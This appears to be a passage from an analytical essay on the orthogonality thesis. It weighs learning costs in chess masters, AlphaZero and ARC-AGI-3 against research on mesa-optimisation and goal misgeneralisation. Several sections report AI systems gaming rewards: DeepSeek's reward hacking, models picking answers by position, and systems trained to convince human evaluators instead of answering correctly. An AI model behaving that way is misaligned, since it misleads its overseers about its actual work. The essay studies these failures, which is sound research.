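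Open-ended goals might be harder to achieve, which would make the gap part of *d*, the cost that reflects a goal's difficulty. Or they might be about as hard but more difficult to supervise. The time people need for a task is a rough measure of its difficulty that doesn't depend on training costs. TTT-Discover beat the best human entries in programming competitions, and those entries probably took skilled people hours to write. Scoring a philosophical argument probably takes a person minutes, yet the models that METR tested fell short. By this measure, difficulty can't explain the gap. The measure is imperfect, because people do some very difficult things quickly, such as recognising a face.

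Mathematical proof is a better comparison, since the goal stayed much the same while the supervision changed. AlphaProof needed Lean because proofs in ordinary language had no automatic checker. MiniMax's *MaxProof* describes how the company trained a model to verify such proofs and used it in reinforcement learning. With this training and a search over possible proofs, MiniMax's M3 model exceeded the human gold-medal threshold on the 2025 Olympiad problems. MiniMax also improved the base model and the search, so we don't know how much the verifier contributed to the result, but a good enough verifier did make it possible to train models on proofs in ordinary language.

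Supervision therefore seems to explain more of the gap than difficulty does, though some open-ended work could also be inherently harder. An experiment could separate the two explanations by training copies of a model on the same mathematical problems, scoring one copy exactly and the others with increasingly unreliable judges. The extra training the others needed to reach the same true accuracy would show how much poor supervision slows learning.

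Most of that difficulty would not count against the strong thesis, because a hired agent would also learn slowly from an unreliable judge. But an imperfect score can also affect what a system values. In Yudkowsky's example, the aliens pay for real paperclips, so the hired agent has a reason to make real ones. A system trained on an imperfect score may instead end up with the goal of doing whatever raises the score. The biology problem in TTT-Discover shows how a high score can differ from the result it is meant to measure. The program beat existing methods on a benchmark for removing noise from measurements of gene activity, but Eric Sun, the biologist who reviewed it, warned that better scores on such metrics may not lead to new biological insight.

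More training on the same score would not fix this and could make the mismatch worse. If every practical way of training had this problem, it would be easier to train systems to pursue goals that a score captures exactly than equally achievable goals that no score captures. That would be close to the pattern Christiano worries about, in which systems can reliably retrain themselves only on goals defined over their sense data. DeepSeek's reward hacking is a mild example from one training method. Better judges may reduce the problem, as they seem to have done for written proofs.

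## Comparisons with the time people need to learn a skill

People also have to build new heuristics when they take up a new pursuit. A lawyer who starts playing chess needs years of practice to play it well, and nobody concludes that the lawyer lacks general intelligence. A machine's need for retraining therefore doesn't by itself rule out general intelligence. It is harder to say how much retraining is compatible with general intelligence, because people differ enormously in how much practice they need.

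### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The AI researcher François Chollet made the cost of learning part of the definition of intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that skill alone is a poor measure, because with unlimited practice or built-in knowledge a system can become very skilled and still generalise badly. He defines intelligence instead as efficiency in acquiring skills over a range of tasks. In simplified form,

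intelligence ≈ the average, over tasks, of (skill × difficulty) / (priors + experience).

Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts, and experience is what it learns from practice. Difficulty is how far the system has to generalise beyond what it has practised.

Suppose three programs reach a skill of 1 at a game with a difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The second has the same priors but needs experience of only 0.2, so it scores 2. The third needs as little experience as the second, but only because it started with priors of 0.4, so it scores 1.

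*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a simpler measure of intelligence, the speed of learning divided by experience, knowledge and built-in structure. This measure leaves out difficulty, so a learner would seem less intelligent whenever it took on something harder. Chollet's difficulty term corrects for this, much as *d* does in the formula for the cost of learning a goal.

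Efficient learning may not be all there is to intelligence. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the ordinary notion of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it. Chollet defines his measure relative to a chosen range of tasks and recommends comparing general AI with people. A high score would therefore be little evidence of how well a system learns to pursue goals that no person has ever had.

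### How long chess players practise

Gobet and Campitelli (2007), in *The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess*, asked 104 Argentinian players how many hours a week they had practised in each year of their lives. They used old rating lists to work out how much players had practised before reaching master level (2,200 Elo). On average, 34 masters had needed 11,053 hours. The fastest needed 3,016 hours and the slowest 23,608, while some players had practised for more than 25,000 hours without becoming masters.

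These are people's own recollections, so some of the spread is probably error. But other studies also find a wide range. The Psychologist reports that in six studies with over 1,000 players, practice accounted for 34% of the variance in skill. Grandmasters in one of those studies had practised for between 832 and 24,284 hours.

Practice also brings diminishing returns. In Gobet and Campitelli's data, each tenfold increase in practice with other people went with a gain of about 243 rating points. A player who gained that much between 100 and 1,000 hours would need another 9,000 hours to gain as much again.

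Everyone in these studies learned the same game with the same winning condition, so the difficulty of the goal can't explain why one master needed eight times as much practice as another. The amount of practice needed depends heavily on the learner. Programs also differed in how well they learned Montezuma's Revenge, where MuZero scored nothing and older programs scored thousands.

### The same comparison in four units

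AlphaZero played 44 million games to learn chess. There is no good count of a master's games, but the masters in Argentina spent an average of 6,727 hours practising with others, including tournaments. That is enough time for about 6,700 one-hour games or 40,000 ten-minute games.

| Unit | Chess master | AlphaZero | AlphaZero relative to the master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 6,700 to 40,000 | 44 million | 1,100 to 6,500 times as many |
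| Elapsed time (hours) | 11,053 | 9 | 1,200 times less |
| Processing time (hours of one brain or one TPU) | 11,053 | 45,000 | 4 times as much |
| Energy (kilowatt-hours) | 220 | 1,800 | 8 times as much |

The energy figures assume 20 watts for a brain and 40 watts for a TPU, which is roughly what Google's engineers measured for a busy first-generation chip in 2017. Counting the whole body at 100 watts would raise the master's total to about 1,100 kilowatt-hours, and counting servers and cooling would raise AlphaZero's.

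The comparison also overstates how much training AlphaZero needed to match a human master, because AlphaZero ended up far stronger than any of them. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, or about 20 million games if it played at a steady rate, and must have passed master level well before that.

A person needs far fewer games than AlphaZero to learn to play well, but far more time. The more useful measure depends on what is scarce, which is attempts for a robot that can break things and time for a company with a deadline.

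The choice of unit can also change which of two objectives appears to require more training. AlphaZero used twice as many games for chess as for Go but only about a quarter of the computation. Someone who finds that one goal requires more retraining than an equally hard one should check whether the difference holds in other units before counting it against the strong thesis.

### Unfamiliar video games

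Chess takes years to learn well, but people can learn a simple video game within minutes. In 2021, Pedro Tsividis and colleagues built a program, EMPA, to learn games in a similar way. EMPA has a built-in assumption that a game consists of objects that affect one another when they touch. It tries interactions it hasn't seen, infers rules from the results, writes the rules as a small program, and plans by running simulations with that program. EMPA needed about as much play as people did to learn 90 Atari-style games. It learns the rules and goal of each game separately but uses the same assumption about objects in all of them.

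Rachit Dubey and colleagues showed in 2018 that people rely on prior knowledge too. They made a platform game with ladders, spikes and a key, then created versions with disguised graphics but the same rules and goal. People finished the original in about two minutes but took more than 20 on the hardest disguised version. Disguising what the objects meant had little effect on a reinforcement learning agent, presumably because it had no prior knowledge of what objects such as ladders are for.

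Someone who already knew the rules would have needed the same moves in the disguised game as in the original. Most of the extra time therefore came from players being unable to use their earlier knowledge. In Chollet's terms, the disguise reduced the players' priors, so the players needed more experience to reach the same skill.

Some comparisons cover only the beginning of a person's learning curve. *VISTA* (2026) defines the human reference score for AI GameStore, another collection of games, as the median score of people who had two minutes to play each game. A program could beat that score and still be much worse than the same people after an hour of play.

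### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released a benchmark in March 2026 to compare how efficiently people and AI systems learn. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 135 games played on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured squares. Players receive no instructions and have to find out how each game works and what counts as winning. The designers avoided words and cultural symbols, and used only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and other agents. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

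The score depends on how many actions a system takes, including those it spends on exploring. Reasoning between actions is free. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, it earns

(*h* / *a*)²,

up to a cap slightly above the human level. A system that takes twice as many actions as people therefore earns 25%, and one that takes ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more.

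The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means only that at least two people solved each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports on 458 members of the public, who had one attempt at each game they saw. On the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) succeeded. The baseline *h* is the median number of actions among only the people who completed the level, so a system that matches it does better than a typical person.

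AI systems' scores rose from almost zero to the maximum in eight months. In the table's third column, the spring score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the scores from July onwards come from ARC Prize's *Results*. The last column gives scores in a standard set-up used for every company's models. These scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

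| 2026 | Model | Listed score | Standard set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.95% | 62.7% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 97.46% | 49.8% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% | 81.2% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% | 70.3% |

In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The higher scores of GPT-6 Astra and the later models come from an adapter that also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that such settings had a large effect on GPT-5.6's scores. The adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking a moment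 ago without writing it down.

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected even AI systems that solved the games to need many more actions.

People still do better on cost. GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. Test participants received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 for each one they solved. At the success rate on the public games, that is about $35 per solved game, though the 55 games in Astra's test are harder. ARC Prize also calculates that the energy a player's brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity, but this is a poor comparison because the price of running a model covers much more than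 energy.

The way a game looks affects models as well as people. *DiG-bench* (2026) describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, designed to keep the original logic as far as possible. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.4% on the official test, cleared every level of the text versions, and people no longer needed fewer steps than it did. The official games are different and harder, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, much of the model's difficulty was apparently in seeing what was on the grid, so its low official score understated how well it could work out unfamiliar rules and goals.

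In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud as they played and compared them with language models. In successful attempts, people drew analogies with something outside the game 26% of the time and models 22%. One player took an object for a teleport pipe from the Mario games, and one model recognised a version of peg solitaire. Models also identified a rule before seeing it in action 7% to 11% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Both groups therefore used knowledge they had before the game. This doesn't mean they learn in the same way, and *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns against treating human-like efficiency as the definition of good reasoning.

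These results support the appeal to general learning more directly than AlphaZero's do, because a single trained model can now work out unfamiliar rules and an unfamiliar objective with less practice than people need. But action counts measure only the cost *c* of each new game. If a developer had already trained the model on thousands of similar games, the score would not include that practice. ARC Prize's paper describes such training as a form of overfitting.

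### Evolution and childhood as a fixed cost

The same objection applies to people. A player who learns a game in two minutes has a brain that evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and has spent a childhood learning how objects behave. A master's 6,700 to 40,000 games are only the last stage of the master's training, whereas AlphaZero's 44 million games are nearly all of its training.

One reply is that evolution and the years of growing up help with everything a person learns later, so only a small share of that time should count toward any one skill. By the age of 18, a person has been awake for roughly 100,000 hours. If that time helps with 100 later skills, it adds 1,000 hours to each, less than a tenth of what the average master spent on chess. Evolution's share is even smaller, because it is also divided among everyone else alive. This is a good reply when comparing people with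 AlphaZero, which started again with random weights for each game. It doesn't distinguish people from language models, because a model's pretraining also helps with a huge number of later objectives.

Evolution's contribution looks vast when measured by the search it took, but quite small when measured by the information it stored, since the human genome could fit in about 750 megabytes. Chollet measures priors as information, so his formula includes what a newborn inherits from evolution but not how long the search took.

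Some childhood learning may also be specific to one skill. In Gobet and Campitelli's sample, about a quarter of those who took up chess seriously by the age of 12 reached international level, compared with 1 in 55 of those who started later. Early starters had higher ratings even after the researchers adjusted for total practice. If early practice is more effective, part of the learning needed to master chess is specific to chess and hard to do later, though talented or enthusiastic children may simply start sooner.

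Learning that is shared across goals can also help some goals much more than others. Children learn to speak without lessons but need years of school to do long division, which a pocket calculator does with a tiny program. People therefore seem to need a lot of the goal-specific effort that *e* stands for. This doesn't refute the strong thesis, since a differently designed learner might find arithmetic easy and conversation hard. But it does mean that general intelligence, as we know it from people, is compatible with some skills taking much more effort to learn than others.

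### What people want to learn

Human data also can't isolate the effect of changing a goal, because people's motives influence what they practise. Gobet and Campitelli note that the deliberate practice theory of expertise allows for inherited differences in motivation and describes such practice as hard work that people don't usually enjoy. People who put in 11,000 hours are therefore an unusual group. We don't know how long someone who dislikes chess would take to become as skilled, because such people give up.

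Someone who takes up chess usually hasn't acquired a new final goal. They may want company, status or an interesting problem, and chess is a new way to get it. The participants in ARC Prize's study earned $5 for each game they solved, so they closely resembled Yudkowsky's hired agents. Their learning curves show how quickly people can pick up a new objective that serves motives they already have.

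A better experiment would keep both the pay and the environment the same. Researchers could teach beginners either Hex or misère Hex, in which connecting two sides of the board loses, then switch each group to the other game and measure how much practice the switch takes. They could compare the result with the transfer experiments on neural networks. The participants' own final goals would still not change, and no ethical experiment could replace them.

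## Whether the agent is the trained system or includes its learning process

A person who masters chess and then takes up Go is the same agent throughout. DeepMind's AlphaZero training code, by contrast, produced one network that plays chess and another that plays Go, and neither can learn the other's game. Anyone who defends the orthogonality thesis by appealing to a general learning algorithm therefore has to decide whether the agent is the trained network alone or also includes the training code.

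### Three candidates

The agent could be the trained system, meaning the network and any search attached to it. The chess version of AlphaZero can take only chess positions as input and output only chess moves, so it can't receive a Go board. Its search would work with the rules of Go but would have no heuristics to guide it, and nothing in the program can start a new training run. It is an agent in a modest sense, since it selects moves by how likely they are to lead to a win.

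Another candidate is a self-training system, which runs its own learning process. Suppose a programmer connected AlphaZero to its training code so that it could build and train a new network whenever it received the rules of a new game. It could then learn Go after chess, using the usual amount of computation. The language-model agents that built a program for Hearthstone Battlegrounds did something similar when they used a learning algorithm as a tool for a game they played badly themselves.

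The last candidate is the whole development process, which for AlphaZero includes DeepMind's researchers, code and chips. It produced expert players of three games and could produce many more. But people supply every objective, and the process doesn't acquire the goal of winning at Go by producing a program that plays to win.

| Candidate | Who supplies the objective | What is general | Is it an agent? |
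|---|---|---|---|
| Trained system | Developers, through training, and sometimes users, through prompts | Only the skills that training gave it | Yes, if it selects actions for their results |
| Self-training system | Its own goal, or whoever gives it a task | Its learning process | Yes, if it learns new skills to serve a goal |
| Development process | The people who run it | The learning algorithm and the engineers' skill | Probably not |

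Defenders who appeal to learning tend to take the generality from the last row and the agency from the first. But to show that a generally intelligent agent could have any goal, the general intelligence and the goal have to be in the same system. This is true even for the weak thesis, which needs only one suitable agent per goal. Training a separate AlphaZero for each game would produce one agent per goal, but each would be intelligent only within its own game.

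### General intelligence as a service

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) places general intelligence in the development process. He argues that standard definitions of superintelligence conflate learning with competence. We call a child intelligent for learning quickly and an expert intelligent for performing well. If a drug stopped an expert from forming long-term memories, we would still call the expert intelligent, so competence doesn't require continued learning even in people.

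AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. They can train a system, freeze it and copy it, and the copies perform without learning anything. They can also train a system on experience that no single system had, as when a company combines the driving records of all its cars to train the next version. Drexler concludes that a fully general learning algorithm would make it possible to acquire any particular skill but wouldn't guarantee that any system had that skill, because time and data are limited.

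In his model, general intelligence is the ability to develop new capabilities, and AI systems can provide it as a service. Some would design new systems, while others would train or test them. General intelligence in this sense is "not itself a thing or an agent". A company could use it to develop a translation system that has a deep knowledge of history and chemistry but no goal beyond the next translation.

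Drexler regards this as support for Bostrom's thesis, since very high intelligence could serve any task, including small tasks with a fixed end. But it supports only part of the thesis. A development process that can produce paperclip designs on request resembles Yudkowsky's hired agent, and does not show whether anyone could build an equally capable system that wanted paperclips for their own sake.

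In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler writes that his model still fits how developers build and organise AI, but that language models differ greatly from anything he had expected. With language models, the trained system is a much better candidate for the agent than it was with AlphaZero. One frozen network can now work out the rules and aim of an unfamiliar game, as the ARC-AGI-3 results show.

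### Claims about training and claims about trained systems

Richard Ngo's *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* separates claims about the process that produces an AI system from claims about the system in use. Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, but arguments about risk have often also assumed what Ben Garfinkel named the process orthogonality thesis. In Ngo's version, one part of the process makes the system intelligent and another gives it goals, and developers can vary either part widely without much effect on how well the other works.

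Ngo argues that we should judge this separately for each way of building a system:

- In a plain tree search it holds. If a programmer reverses the scores of all outcomes, the search becomes good at losing.
- In Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, it fails, because the designers would have had to rewrite many of its chess heuristics for a different aim.
- In ordinary machine learning it looks even less plausible. Only some objectives make a system intelligent, since a network trained on a very simple task never needs complex skills. Limited training data can also make some goals impossible to instil.
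- It might mostly hold if pretraining supplied nearly all of a system's skill and later training supplied its goals.

The last case roughly describes language models. But DeepSeek's additional training for R1 was meant to improve the model's reasoning, so the later stage changes skill as well as aims. Ngo also considers plugging a separately trained reward model into a planner, which is close to the planner with a replaceable objective. The reward model would have to interpret the planner's internal descriptions of outcomes. Ngo expects training the two together to work much better, but joint training would tie the goal to the planner again.

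Elsewhere Ngo distinguishes two routes to general intelligence. On the task-based route, developers train a system for each task, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns skills on tasks with plentiful data and applies them to others with little or no further training. Ngo doubts that the task-based route can produce systems that do jobs such as running a company, because there are few chief executives to learn from and no simulation is realistic enough to train on instead.

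Training a specialist for every objective means repeating the training each time, but it lets developers choose what each specialist learns to do. If one system generalises to everything, a new task can require almost no further training. But nobody trained the system on most of the situations it will meet, so what it pursues there depends on how its aims generalise.

(The line between training and use can also blur. A commenter on Ngo's post noted that KataGo kept training while people used it, and test-time training is another example. *Breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* treats the distinction as several separate differences, such as whether the weights change and whether mistakes matter, which need not go together.)

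### From "trained on X" to "pursues X"

The appeal to learning assumes that training on an objective produces a system that pursues it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, question this by distinguishing what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap doesn't search for anything. They define an optimiser as a system that searches through possibilities, such as plans, for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

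A trained network could be an optimiser in this sense. The training process would have an objective chosen by the developers, which Hubinger and colleagues call the base objective. The network would have a different one, the mesa-objective, which happened to produce good results in training. In their example, an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to reach doors or red things, and nobody could tell which until it encountered a blue door.

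They use a simple model to argue that varied training favours networks that search. Suppose an environment has *N* kinds of situation that each need a different policy. Training has a total optimising power of *P*, and spends *f*(*x*) of it on producing a network that can search with power *x*. The rest goes on heuristics, spread evenly over the situations, so each situation receives

(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*.

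For example, if *P* = 10,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*², the best choice with 10 kinds of situation is *x* = 5, which raises the total per situation only from 1,000 to 1,002.5. With 100 kinds, the best choice is *x* = 50, and the total rises from 100 to 125. With 1,000 kinds, all of the training should go into search, which raises the total from 10 to 100. If this is right, a network that must handle very many objectives will tend to work out plans for itself, and its own objective will matter more. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it assumes that learning to search is equally hard however varied the situations are.

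AlphaZero avoids much of the problem because people wrote its search, which uses the rules of the game to determine exactly which final positions are wins. The network's value estimates could still be wrong about positions unlike those in training, but the search corrects them whenever it reaches the end of a game. MuZero's search evaluates positions using only learned predictions of reward and value, so it lacks that protection.

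Hubinger and colleagues also compare training with evolution, which selected people for spreading their genes but produced people who use contraception. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects the comparison. He estimates that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, while evolution takes a single step. Ordinary AI training has no such inner learner, because it adjusts the network itself at every step. His objection is much weaker for a self-training system, which could learn a great deal between its developers' interventions.

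### Whether trained systems want reward

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues that a system trained by reward need not want reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If developers reward a robot for picking up rubbish, training reinforces the routines that recognise rubbish and move towards it, so the robot may seek rubbish but not the reward signal. Drexler makes the related observation that trained agents use their skills without receiving any reward.

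*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The two views are easier to reconcile if we look at how each algorithm uses reward. AIXI selects actions by the reward it predicts, so reward is its target by design. When an algorithm uses reward only to adjust a policy's weights, the policy need not predict reward.

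Turner's argument is strongest for networks that start from random weights. A language model is trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen an existing tendency to think about reward. Turner has since accepted this and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. Either way, the developers' choice of reward doesn't determine what the system will pursue.

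### Experiments with a moved coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested directly whether an agent trained on an objective goes on to pursue it. They used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

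They call this goal misgeneralisation and define it by two conditions. The agent must earn little reward in the new environment, and its behaviour must be more probable for an agent with some goal than for an arbitrary policy. The second condition excludes mere incompetence, such as a robot falling into the first pit.

The raw scores can be misleading because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained for 200 million steps got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference might mean only that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

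Three of the other results from Langosco and colleagues bear on which goals training tends to produce:

- An agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it went for the gem 89% of the time.
- An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it often collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.
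- In CoinRun, the policy learned to move right, while the value function learned to expect reward at a particular location. Two parts of one agent had therefore learned different goals.

The maze with the gem is close to a test with symmetric goals, because the researchers placed both objects at random. Reaching lines is about as hard as reaching yellow things, yet the training produced an agent that mostly followed colour. Training this agent to reach lines would therefore take extra examples, which looks like a surcharge *e* for this type of network and training.

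The extra training can be modest. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of training levels made the CoinRun agent much more likely to pursue the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah et al., 2022) found that an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level could collect them anywhere. But the researchers already knew which two goals to separate. Developers of a system with broad abilities would have to think of every feature that happened to accompany success in training.

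The same failure occurs in language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question in the set, but the models learned to choose by position and kept doing so on questions outside the training data. Training on this reward also separated the models' reasoning from their choice of answer, so a model can still be able to reason about a question while choosing its answer on some other basis.

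The scores here were already correct, so better scoring would not have helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes this problem from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. In one example of misspecification, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

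These experiments weaken the appeal to learning. AlphaZero and its successors show that a general algorithm can produce competence at a very wide range of tasks, but not that it can install any final goal. A system can become competent at a task while pursuing something that merely accompanied success in training. The weak thesis could still be true, since some other training run or design might install the goal. But a defender needs separate evidence for that, which the amount of computation needed to learn chess or Go doesn't provide.

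### Agents that retrain themselves

A system that trains itself faces the same problem its developers faced. Suppose an agent that wants paperclips trains a new component to design factories. It has to make sure that the component aims to produce paperclips rather than something that accompanied them in the training examples, such as a high reading on a production counter. Even if each round of retraining had only an independent 1% chance of corrupting the goal, the goal would have about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rounds.

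Paul Christiano's reported worry about goals defined over sense data concerns this kind of supervision. According to Yudkowsky, who allows that he may be misquoting him, Christiano gives significant probability, though not the most, to the view that only some achievable goals can remain stable in powerful agents with realistic resources. An agent that wants a high number on a counter can score every new component exactly, but one that wants paperclips in the outside world has to recognise them, and the parts that do this may need retraining too. Kindness would be even harder to score, so the view would be bad news for anyone who hopes to build a kind AI.

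The usual reply appeals to reflective stability, an agent's tendency to preserve its goal when it changes itself. Yudkowsky's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he foresees the murders and doesn't want them. Similarly, a paperclip maximiser would reject any change it expected to result in fewer paperclips. Yudkowsky also cites mathematical work on tiling agents, which build successors that share their goals. The designs in this work leave the choice of goal completely open.

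But Gandhi can refuse the pill only because he knows what it does. The argument shows that an agent has a reason to protect its goal, whereas Christiano worries that the agent might not be able to tell that a change was harmful. The CoinRun agent came to ignore coins although nobody wanted it to, and its designers found out only by moving the coin.

Tiling agents don't yet resolve the worry either. As of early 2017, the computing time of the most advanced design grew roughly as a double exponential in the size of the statements it considered. If the time were exactly 2 to the power 2ⁿ, a statement of size 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of size 10 more than 10³⁰⁸. Yudkowsky challenged sceptics to explain why efficient designs would be possible for only some goals, and that challenge applies here too. Christiano's suggestion about sense data is a possible answer, though nobody has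 shown that it is correct.

An agent could reduce the risk by retraining less of itself. AlphaZero's training loop continually changes the network, but the rules of the game still determine who won, so a bad update weakens its play without changing what counts as a win. Drexler points out that a system can also gain a capability without changing itself, by building a separate system that has it. The paperclip agent could keep its paperclip detector fixed and treat its factory designer as a tool whose proposals it checks. This works as long as the detector does, but Taylor's argument about concepts suggests that the detector might need revision once the agent's understanding of the world had changed enough.

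Yudkowsky's hired agent seems to have an advantage here, because the aliens count the paperclips and the agent can use its earnings to score every new component exactly. An agent that wants paperclips has to count them itself. But if the aliens can count paperclips reliably, some agent could use the same method, and its extra work should be at most building and maintaining the counter. Nobody knows how to build a reliable counter for kindness, so the aliens couldn't pay for kindness accurately either, and the hired agent would lose its advantage.
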